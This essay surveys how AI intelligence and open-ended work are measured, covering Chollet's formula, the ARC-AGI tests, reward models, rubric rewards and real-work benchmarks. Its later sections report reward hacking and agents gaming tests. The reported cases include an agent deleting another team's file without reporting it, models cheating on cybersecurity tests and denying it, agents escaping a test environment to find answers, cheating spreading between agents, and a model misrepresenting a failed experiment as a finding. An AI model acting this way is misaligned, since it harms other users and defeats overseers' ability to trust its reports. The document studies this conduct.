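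In *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* (2016), Kristinn Thórisson and colleagues argued that AI researchers cannot vary a task the way an aeronautical engineer can vary the wind speed to measure its effect on an aircraft. Researchers also cannot say how different two tasks are, or which features make one harder. The paper calls for a theory that describes whole classes of tasks by their parameters, so that researchers could evaluate a system meant for tasks nobody can specify in advance. Such a theory would add a measure of how different tasks are to Majumdar's framework, where replacing 6% of the tasks counts as the same change whether the new ones are almost identical to the old or completely unlike them. But the paper only outlines the theory, for physical tasks, and someone still has to choose the parameters. There may be no agreed set for a problem such as writing a fugue.

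Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind dispensed with tasks altogether in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). They consider a system that produces a sequence of artefacts, such as designs or proofs, and an observer who tries to predict them. Let L(t, T) be the observer's expected loss in predicting artefact number T after seeing the first t. The system is open-ended for that observer if its output is both novel and learnable:

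- Novel: for every t and every T > t, some later artefact T′ has L(t, T′) > L(t, T).
- Learnable: whenever t < t′ < T, L(t′, T) < L(t, T).

Suppose a student reads a mathematics journal, and their loss in predicting issue T after reading t issues is L(t, T) = T − t. After ten issues, the loss is 2 for issue 12 and 5 for issue 15, so later issues are harder to predict. After 14 issues, the loss for issue 15 falls to 1, so reading helps. The journal meets both conditions for being open-ended for this student. It is not open-ended for someone who cannot follow the mathematics, because reading more issues does not help them, or for someone who already knows every theorem, because nothing in it is new. A fair coin meets neither condition, because every toss has a loss of one bit however many the observer has seen.

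The definition requires no goal, but it does require an observer with a way of predicting and a loss, and these contain an inductive bias. No finite record can confirm that a system meets the conditions, because they refer to an endless future. Those who prefer a fixed standard can also object that novelty and learnability are not enough for value, since a machine that prints ever more intricate wallpaper might satisfy both conditions. Defenders can answer that a reward chosen in advance cannot allow for goals that emerge only during the work, as they did for the composer whom Reitman recorded. That is true, but under the definition we could judge only whether a particular listener kept being surprised by the composer's fugues and learning from them, not whether any of the fugues was good.

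## Chollet's measure of intelligence and tests that do not state the goal

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into skill at new tasks. He also published a set of puzzles to test this. Their successors, the ARC-AGI tests, now include video games with no instructions or stated goal.

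### Why skill is not enough

Chollet argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce that skill by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying unlimited training data. A person who plays chess well must have learned it with abilities that also work elsewhere, because nobody is born knowing chess. We cannot assume the same of a machine, since a chess program can beat every human and be useless at everything else.

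Chollet separates the learner from the skill program, which is the program the learner produces for a particular task. For example, a training algorithm for games is a learner, and the network it produces for one game is a skill program. The learner first goes through a curriculum, a series of situations with feedback. Its final skill program then has to handle new situations without further help from the learner.

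Chollet's formula for the intelligence of a learner is

I = average over tasks T of [ ω θ Σ_C p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value we place on reaching it. The sum covers every curriculum C that brings the learner to that level, and p(C) is the probability of C. The remaining terms use K(x | y), the length of the shortest program that produces x given y as input. S is the shortest program that solves the task, L₀ is the learner before training, Lₜ is the learner at step t, and dₜ is the data it receives at that step.

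- Priors, P = [K(S) − K(S | L₀)] / K(S), are the share of the solution that the learner already contains.
- Experience, E = Σₜ [K(S | Lₜ) − K(S | Lₜ, dₜ)] / K(S), is the relevant information that the learner receives and does not yet have.
- Generalisation difficulty, GD = K(S | F, L₀) / K(S), is the share of the solution still missing if we know L₀ and F, the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations.

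Suppose the shortest program that plays a certain card game well takes 1,000 bits, and a learner's initial state supplies 400 of them, so P = 0.4. If the learner absorbs the other 600 bits the first time it sees them, E = 0.6. With GD = 0.2, the formula's fraction is 0.2/(0.4 + 0.6) = 0.2. A slower learner with the same priors has to see information repeatedly before absorbing it, and each repetition until then counts as new experience. If its experience totals 1,600 bits, its fraction is 0.2/(0.4 + 1.6) = 0.1. A third learner that contains the complete solution from the start has a generalisation difficulty of zero, so it scores zero on this game however well it plays.

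Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with a learner that sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true", and must later classify −0.1, which is "true". One of the shortest rules that fit the first two cases, "true if the number is above zero", misclassifies the third. A longer program that stores the old cases and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. Chollet concludes that preparing for future cases requires a longer program, and that a learner which merely finds the simplest program for past data can succeed only where the generalisation difficulty is zero.

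Under Chollet's measure, if the taxi tariff is a straight line, and a straight line is also the shortest rule that fits the recorded trips, then learning the tariff adds nothing to a learner's intelligence score. The measure therefore leaves out the tasks on which a preference for short programs works best. This makes sense if the aim is to isolate adaptation to novelty, but finding the shortest rule can take a lot of ingenuity, which the formula does not count.

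### What can be computed, and why the priors are fixed

No program can compute K in general, so nobody can calculate P, E or GD exactly. We can estimate whether a skill program reaches the level θ by running it on new situations. People choose the values ω and the range of tasks, which Chollet calls the scope. He acknowledges that these choices define a "subjective frame of reference", whereas the Legg–Hutter measure covers all computable environments. He suggests that a computable approximation of the formula could serve as a training objective, but considers it impractical to quantify a system's prior knowledge fully.

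His solution is to hold the priors equal instead of measuring them. If two systems start with similar knowledge and learn the same tasks to the same level, the one that needs less experience is the more intelligent. Since the aim is to compare machines with people, the allowed knowledge should be what people are born with. Chollet takes the list from a theory in developmental psychology called Core Knowledge, which has four parts:

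- Objects are connected wholes that persist over time and affect each other only by contact.
- Some objects are agents, which have goals and pursue them efficiently.
- Small numbers can be compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has distances, directions, and an inside and outside.

A fair test may rely on this innate knowledge but not on language, arrows, or concepts such as "cat". Chollet accepts that psychologists have not established exactly what this knowledge includes. He excludes learning strategies from it, even innate ones, because they are what he wants to measure. In machine learning, both the knowledge and the strategies count as inductive bias, and he admits that the boundary between them is subjective.

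### A puzzle with two examples

The original test, now called ARC-AGI-1, uses grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. Each task shows about three pairs of input and output grids and then one new input. The test-taker has to work out the rule, choose the size of the output grid and fill in every cell. Only an exact answer counts.

Here is a simple invented task in this format, in which G is green, Y is yellow and a dot is an empty cell.

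```
Example 1:   . G G G .        . G G G .
             . G . G .   ->   . G Y G .
             . G G G .        . G G G .

Example 2:   . . . . . . .        . . . . . . .
             G . G . G G G        G . G . G G G
             G . G . G . G   ->   G . G . G Y G
             G G G . G G G        G G G . G G G

Test:        . G G G G .
             . G . . G .   ->   ?
             . G G G G .
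```

The first example fits the rule that a cell turns yellow if it has green on its left and right, but the second example rules this out, because several such cells stay empty. Two other rules fit both examples. One is "fill any space that green encloses", and the other is "fill any empty cell whose four neighbours are all green". In the test grid, the first of these rules fills both cells of the gap, while the second fills neither, because each cell has an empty neighbour.

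Most people would probably fill both, since they see a closed shape with an inside. But in a programming language that can only look up neighbouring cells, the rule about four neighbours is likely to be shorter, because finding an enclosed space takes a search. A learner that chose the shortest program in that language would get the test wrong, so the task has some generalisation difficulty. In a language with a built-in command for "inside", the correct rule would be shorter and the difficulty would disappear. Core Knowledge, like the choice of universal machine in Solomonoff induction, determines which rules are short.

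Machines took years to become good at these puzzles. In a 2020 competition, the winning program tried combinations of hand-written operations and solved about 20%. By 2024 the best entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a neural network's weights on the examples of each puzzle before it answers. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has harder puzzles that take people about 300 seconds on average instead of 30. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best score in the 2025 competition was 24%, at 20 cents per task. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% in December 2026, and that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%.

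### Games without instructions

Both of these tests have a clear goal, which is to produce the missing grid. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released a test that leaves the goal open too. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, a player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The prompt for language models begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It does not explain what the objects are, what the keys do or what counts as winning.

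Each game has several levels, and a level ends when the player meets its hidden condition. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar symbols and similarities to existing games. They also wanted the games to differ from each other, and used a check that resembles Chollet's formula. If one program could solve two games and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too alike.

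Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people finished each one, not that a typical person would finish them all. The foundation has made 25 games public for demonstration and keeps 110 hidden for testing, half of which it reserves for its competition.

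The score compares the number of actions a system takes with a human baseline, roughly the median among the people who completed the level. If the baseline is h actions and the system takes a, the level's score is

min(1.15, h/a)²

A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The cap limits the reward for finding a shortcut that the designers missed. The formula allows a maximum of about 132%, although the accompanying text gives 115%. Later levels count more, so in a game with five levels the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. If a system matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth, it scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or about 47%. The total for a game also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

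Only moves in the game count as actions. A system can reason for any length of time between moves, so the score measures how much experience it needs, not how much it computes. Blind exploration lowers the score because it uses many moves. The winner of a 2025 preview competition trained a network to predict which actions would change the screen, then explored widely, hoping to find a solution by chance. This system scored 12.58% on three hidden games.

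### From under 1% to 100% in nine months

At launch, the best general-purpose model scored 0.5%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The two figures come from different harnesses, the software that shows a model the state of the game and passes on its moves. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off. The table gives the best scores in each.

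| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Faisal reports the December figures and the results of the year's competition, where entries had to run offline on limited hardware. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 part with 72.56%. The $700,000 Grand Prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

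ARC Prize also found that Astra, with the adapter and at the highest reasoning effort, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The best models tended either to miss how a game works or to play it about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected action counts to keep distinguishing humans from machines, because even a successful AI system might need to explore much more.

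Astra still cost more than the human participants. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game finished. Chollet's formula does not include this difference, although he noted in 2019 that one could add terms for computation, time or energy.

### Notes that work like a model of the game

ARC Prize found that Astra turned what it saw into short symbolic notes. In one game, the player changes the lengths of coloured mechanisms, and Astra wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The numbers 8 and 10 stand for colours, and the plan lists the changes in order. Other notes recorded which screen position operated which control, or where the player was and which way it was facing. Other models had written similar notes, but Astra's were more precise and compact.

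When ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, it built separate tools for each game. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for the combat rules and moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. These results are not comparable with those of the human participants, who had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

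Other researchers have used external software to make models work this way. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) describes a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything it has seen, and plan inside it. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the harness scored 98.98% on the public games, although it ran the harder games again with the stronger model and kept the better result. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) uses an open model that tries short batches of moves and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. The model scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games.

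These methods resemble the search for a hypothesis that fits the data, but unlike the taxi visitor, the player can collect the evidence it needs by choosing a move whose result would differ under two hypotheses. A symbolic model helps because one line such as "this key extends the red bar" applies to every later level. The notes and programs are good evidence that Astra represented the rules in a reusable form, but they do not show how it arrived at the right rule.

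### What the harness gap means

Astra and the games were the same in both harnesses, so the difference between 62.7% and 99.9% must come from what the model could keep between moves. The effect of reasoning effort supports this. Across effort settings, Astra's scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter, where it did well even with no extra reasoning.

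OpenAI had found the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, as it describes in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from its past actions and brief notes. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in that harness, but Sol solved all six levels once it kept its reasoning and condensed its history. According to *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the changes raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to a sixth. The 13.3% was for the public games, which are easier than the hidden games on which Sol scored 7.8%.

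In Chollet's terms, a learner that forgets needs the same information repeatedly, which increases E and lowers its score. It is debatable whether the forgetting should be attributed to the learner or to the test. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should succeed in the standard harness, where deciding what to write down is part of the task, and that a shared interface allows a fair comparison between companies. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human participants remembered their reasoning from one move to the next.

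The adapter also differs from harnesses that contain advice about the games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one that Duke University researchers built while working with three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on one variant of a fourth game from 0% to 97.1%, but on a different game the model scored 0% with or without it. With such a harness, some of the inductive bias comes from the designers, and it helps only where their strategy suits the game. The adapter preserves the model's reasoning but adds no information about any game, so Astra's 99.9% is harder to attribute to the adapter's designers.

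### Learned priors or efficient inference?

A player may need few actions because it draws good conclusions from few observations, or because it starts with so much relevant knowledge that it has little left to find out. Chollet's formula puts both priors and experience in the denominator so that a system cannot gain by exchanging one for the other. The ARC-AGI-3 score counts only actions, which stand in for experience, and relies on the games to keep the priors equal.

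This assumption is doubtful for large language models, which have learned from huge amounts of text and code, including a great deal about puzzles, games and search algorithms. In 2019, Chollet wrote that nobody should use such a test on systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes. The human players also had more than innate knowledge, since most adults have seen video games, and a person who has played many will try sensible things first. So Astra's lower action counts show that it learned the games with less interaction than typical people needed, but not that it is more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

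Training on similar puzzles is a more specific concern. A developer can have a model generate ARC-like tasks, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning, and can repeat this millions of times. The model then needs much less adaptation on the real test, even if it has never seen the exact puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that something like this happened with the first two tests, whether or not the companies intended it. It cites as evidence that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, when given grids of numbers, called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning. ARC uses those colours, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

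This shows that the model had learned about ARC's format, but not how much of its score depended on that knowledge. The foundation responded by making the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games different from the public ones, so a player cannot succeed simply by memorising the public games and has to discover the rules of each hidden game. Practice on many invented games of the same type could still give a more general advantage, and the scores alone cannot distinguish the effect of such practice from a broader ability to learn.

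Small systems offer some evidence that a good share of the older puzzles can be solved without wide knowledge of the world. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a solver that uses no neural networks. It searches for programs that compress the examples well, guided by hand-written detectors for Core Knowledge, and it solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. But the first system's priors came from its programmers, and the second's must have come from its design and training data, so both still relied on considerable prior knowledge.

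Astra's success most plausibly comes from both strong learned priors and real inference about each game. Without inference, a model could not reliably complete unfamiliar games in which it has to discover what counts as winning. Astra's priors probably explain part of its speed, but measuring how much would require something like Chollet's P, which nobody can compute.

### A hidden goal is still a goal

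ARC-AGI-3 does not tell the player the goal, but the designers know it exactly, and each game contains a program that checks after every move whether the level is complete. The problem is therefore well-defined in McCarthy's sense, although, unusually, the solver has to find out what the test is by acting. A player who reaches the right state by luck will see the level end and can use that to work out what the next level requires.

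The composer Reitman recorded had no such signal, and nobody had fixed a condition in advance that more exploration could have uncovered. ARC Prize has a similar reservation about Astra's result. It considers the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals" and lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

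The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require solvers to come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. Designers can easily write an automatic check for a maze because they know what the exit looks like, but writing one for good ideas they have not thought of is much harder.

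## Training and judging AI on tasks without a checkable answer

Developers train language models on many tasks that, like the ARC-AGI-3 games, can be checked automatically. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem many times. A program compares each attempt with a known answer or runs it through tests, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If the task is to multiply 17 by 23, the reward is 1 for 391 and 0 for anything else. This works well for mathematics and programming, but *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that it depends on having a correct answer to check against.

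A tactful email to a landlord about broken heating can't be checked against a correct answer. For tasks like this, developers use a score that a computer can calculate, usually from a model of human preferences or from a model that grades the response against a list of criteria.

### Models of human preference

Most people find it easier to choose between two emails than to give one email a mark. Developers collect such choices and use them to train a reward model, a neural network that gives each answer a score r. They usually assume that the choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952:

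P(A preferred to B) = e^(r(A)) / (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B)))

This is the formula we used for the colleague who chooses between tea and coffee, with β = 1. Only the difference between the scores matters. If A scores 1 point more than B, the formula predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time, and if A scores 2 points more, 88%. Training lowers the average loss, −ln P, over the choices people made. If the network gives the preferred email a 2 and the other a 1, the loss for that pair is 0.31. Swapping the scores raises it to 1.31. The language model is then trained by reinforcement learning to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

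In 2022, OpenAI used this method on a model with 1.3 billion weights, and people preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. However, a single score per answer cannot represent everything about people's choices. Suppose 73 out of 100 people always prefer a short email and the other 27 always prefer a long one. The reward model scores the short email 1 point higher, just as it would if everybody slightly preferred the short one.

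The scores are also least reliable for answers unlike any that people compared, and reinforcement learning tends to produce such answers. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Leo Gao and colleagues used a second, "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. Training a language model to score higher on the ordinary reward model eventually lowered its score on the gold one.

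### Scoring an email with a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer. Training with one usually goes like this:

1. An expert or a language model writes criteria for a prompt and gives each a weight.
2. The model in training writes several answers.
3. Another language model, the judge, marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0).
4. A program calculates the reward for each answer.
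5. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives a common formula for the reward:

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

Here w is the weight of a criterion and s is the judge's mark. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) notes that a verifiable reward is the special case with a single criterion, "matches the correct answer".

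Suppose the model writes this for the tenant: "The heating stopped working on Monday. Please could you have it repaired by Friday?" It also writes a longer version that adds: "I am at home all day, every day. You have legal duties as a landlord."

| Criterion | Weight | Short email | Longer email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains what is broken and since when | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Asks for a repair by a particular date | 3 | 1 | 1 |
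| Offers times for a visit | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Mentions the landlord's legal duties | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward | | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The longer email gets full marks, but it is worse than the short one. The model invented the tenant's availability, so a plumber may arrive while the tenant is at work, and the last sentence is not tactful. If the model writes three emails like the short one and one like the longer one, the average reward is 0.775. The longer email scores 0.225 above that, so training makes this kind of invention more likely.

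The judge applied every criterion correctly here, and the fault is in the rubric, which does not require the email to be true or tactful. A judge can also misapply a criterion, for instance by accepting "as soon as possible" as a specific date.

### How well rubrics and judges work

Training with rubrics can improve a model's answers to open-ended questions. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, models trained with rubrics scored up to about 30% higher, in relative terms, on a set of medical conversations than models trained on a judge's single overall rating. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work in which combining verifiable rewards for problems with definite answers and rubric rewards for open questions did better than using either alone. Rubrics help even in mathematics, because they can penalise a faulty step in a solution that happens to reach the right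 answer.

AI judges often agree with people. In a 2023 experiment by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 and human experts compared pairs of chatbot answers. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. But the chatbots had not been trained to score well with GPT-4. A model trained to score well with a judge learns to produce whatever that judge overrates, so a judge that agreed with people before the training may not agree with them afterwards.

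To detect this, *Rubric Dropout* uses two judges. The ordinary judge provides the reward. Every 20 training steps, both it and a stronger judge from a different model family grade answers to unfamiliar prompts. If the ordinary judge accepts all four criteria for an email and the stronger one accepts three, the ordinary judge has overclaimed on a quarter of them. A growing gap between their scores suggests that the model is learning to exploit the ordinary judge's errors, although the stronger judge can also be wrong.

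A stronger judge does not correct a bad rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model on medical questions with a judge that applied the rubric well. Three leading AI models then compared its answers with those it gave before training. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it. Doctors might have disagreed with these overall judgements, but the reversal is hard to explain unless the rubric left out much of what makes a medical answer good.

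In ordinary training, several of a judge's biases may act at once, which makes it hard to tell what went wrong. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted known biases in a judge. Because they knew which answers the judge would overrate, they could see when the reward began to diverge from the answers' real quality. They used this setup to study which biases a model discovers easily and which it can exploit most.

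Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out some criteria at random at each step, so that the model never trains twice on the same rubric. *RubricArmor* looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training starts. Dropping criteria at random would reduce how often the tenant's email is rewarded for the invented availability, but only a new criterion could penalise it.

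### Does skill at checkable tasks carry over?

Developers would have less need for rubrics if training on mathematics and code also made models better at writing emails or planning research, but the evidence that it does is mixed. In 2025, Maggie Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 openly available models given extra training in reasoning, and found that most of those that got better at mathematics improved little elsewhere. They then trained one model on mathematics alone in different ways. Reinforcement learning also improved the model in other subjects, while training it to imitate worked solutions often made it worse in them.

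The training method therefore matters as well as the subject. But many of the other subjects, such as coding and science questions, also had checkable answers, so the result is only indirect evidence about work that calls for taste or judgement.

### Agents that game their tests

*RubricArmor* defines reward hacking as raising the score on an imperfect substitute for a goal in a way that lowers success at the goal itself. The term also covers agents that cheat on a task, for example by changing the program that scores them. They can cheat even when a mechanical test exists, because the test may cover only part of what people want.

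The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The tracker uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

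The table shows how often some of the 20 models cheated, as an average share of runs. The figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
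| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences are too large for frequent cheating to be an unavoidable result of training capable agents. A low average can still hide a problem, since an agent that cheats in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 also scores 0.8%. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, which stops developers from training on them.

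Agents also cheat on tests of their abilities. In July 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. In the same month, according to InternetUA, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for answers to a cybersecurity test. The US standards agency NIST has searched records of earlier evaluations for agents that used information the test was not supposed to give them. People confirmed every case NIST reported, but the agency warns that its search may have missed others.

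Cheating can also spread between agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record.

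The agents' inferences about what the task was could explain part of the first-round cheating. If the stated rule is that passing the tests is enough, a teammate's trick that passes may look like a permitted solution. But this explanation fits another of Vaid's results less well. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. An agent trying to work out the user's goal should have treated a rejection as strong evidence that the trick was not wanted.

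### Work with loose instructions

Tests of real work avoid some of these problems because people judge the result. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best of six models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria Epoch applies to its employees. Epoch would have rejected or revised every output.

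The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at picking up a style from examples or making judgements. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics but produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A mechanical check might have passed the experiment because it ran and produced numbers.

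Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six met the standard for employees, not even the two that led Epoch's index of general capabilities. But the set of tasks changes as AI improves. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task, which it now partly automates, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. Removing tasks that models have mastered lowers their average result.

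The Remote Labor Index uses complete projects from freelance platforms, each with the client's original brief and the work a professional delivered. Human evaluators decide whether an agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, work that Scale AI valued at $1,720. By November 2026, Anthropic was reporting 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

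Some of this progress may have come from fixing simple faults. Scale AI found that 45.6% of the failed submissions in 2025 were below a professional standard, and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, with shortened videos, missing files or empty folders. An agent can learn to check for an empty folder without learning what clients like. Still, an agent could not have reached 41.3% by submitting complete but poor work, so quality must have improved too.

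This score is compatible with Epoch's result, because an agent that does 41% of projects well and the rest badly earns a high score on the index. Still, nobody can give that agent a whole job without checking each piece of work.

Software is a middle case, because tests can check whether code runs but not whether it is well designed. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's changes to it. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) continues this with larger tasks and stricter criteria. A solution's score is the weighted total of the criteria it meets, or zero if it fails any "blocking" criterion. If "invents no facts" had been a blocking criterion for the tenant's email, the longer version would have scored 0 instead of 1.

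| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

Two weeks later, Anthropic reported 49.1% on the new version for Fable 5.2. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, thinks models still struggle to infer what users intend and to respect unstated constraints. The lower scores don't measure this weakness alone, because the new reference solutions also change 89% more lines of code on average.

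### Asking the user

A model that hasn't been told when the tenant is at home could reply with a question. Ordinary training discourages this, because a judge that scores one reply at a time will usually score a complete email above a question. In 2025, Shirley Wu and colleagues built a system called CollabLLM to correct this. During training, a simulated user continues the conversation after each possible reply, and the reward depends on how the whole conversation turns out. A question that leads to a better email later therefore gets a higher reward than a hasty first draft.

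CollabLLM performed on average 18.5% better on its tasks than the systems Wu's team compared it with. In a study with 201 people, it raised their satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%.

In the same year, Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested coding agents on descriptions of software faults with details removed. Letting the agents ask a simulated user for the missing information improved their performance by up to 74% over working from the incomplete description alone. But the models were often poor at recognising which descriptions were incomplete, so an agent may not ask when it needs to.

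The simulated users in this research already have the missing information, whereas someone choosing a photograph for a grandmother may not be able to say what makes a good one. Seeing three candidates might help them decide. A system could help by making suggestions, but it would be harder to score because there is no settled goal to compare the result with.

### Is the gap growing or closing?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but note that most evaluations of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily checked results. In their first test of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading agents wrote.

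*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues) argues that benchmarks favour tasks that people can specify precisely and grade automatically. Such tasks are easy to train for, so scores on them can exaggerate what a system will do in practice. Scores can also be too low, because benchmarks often allow agents only small budgets and little time.

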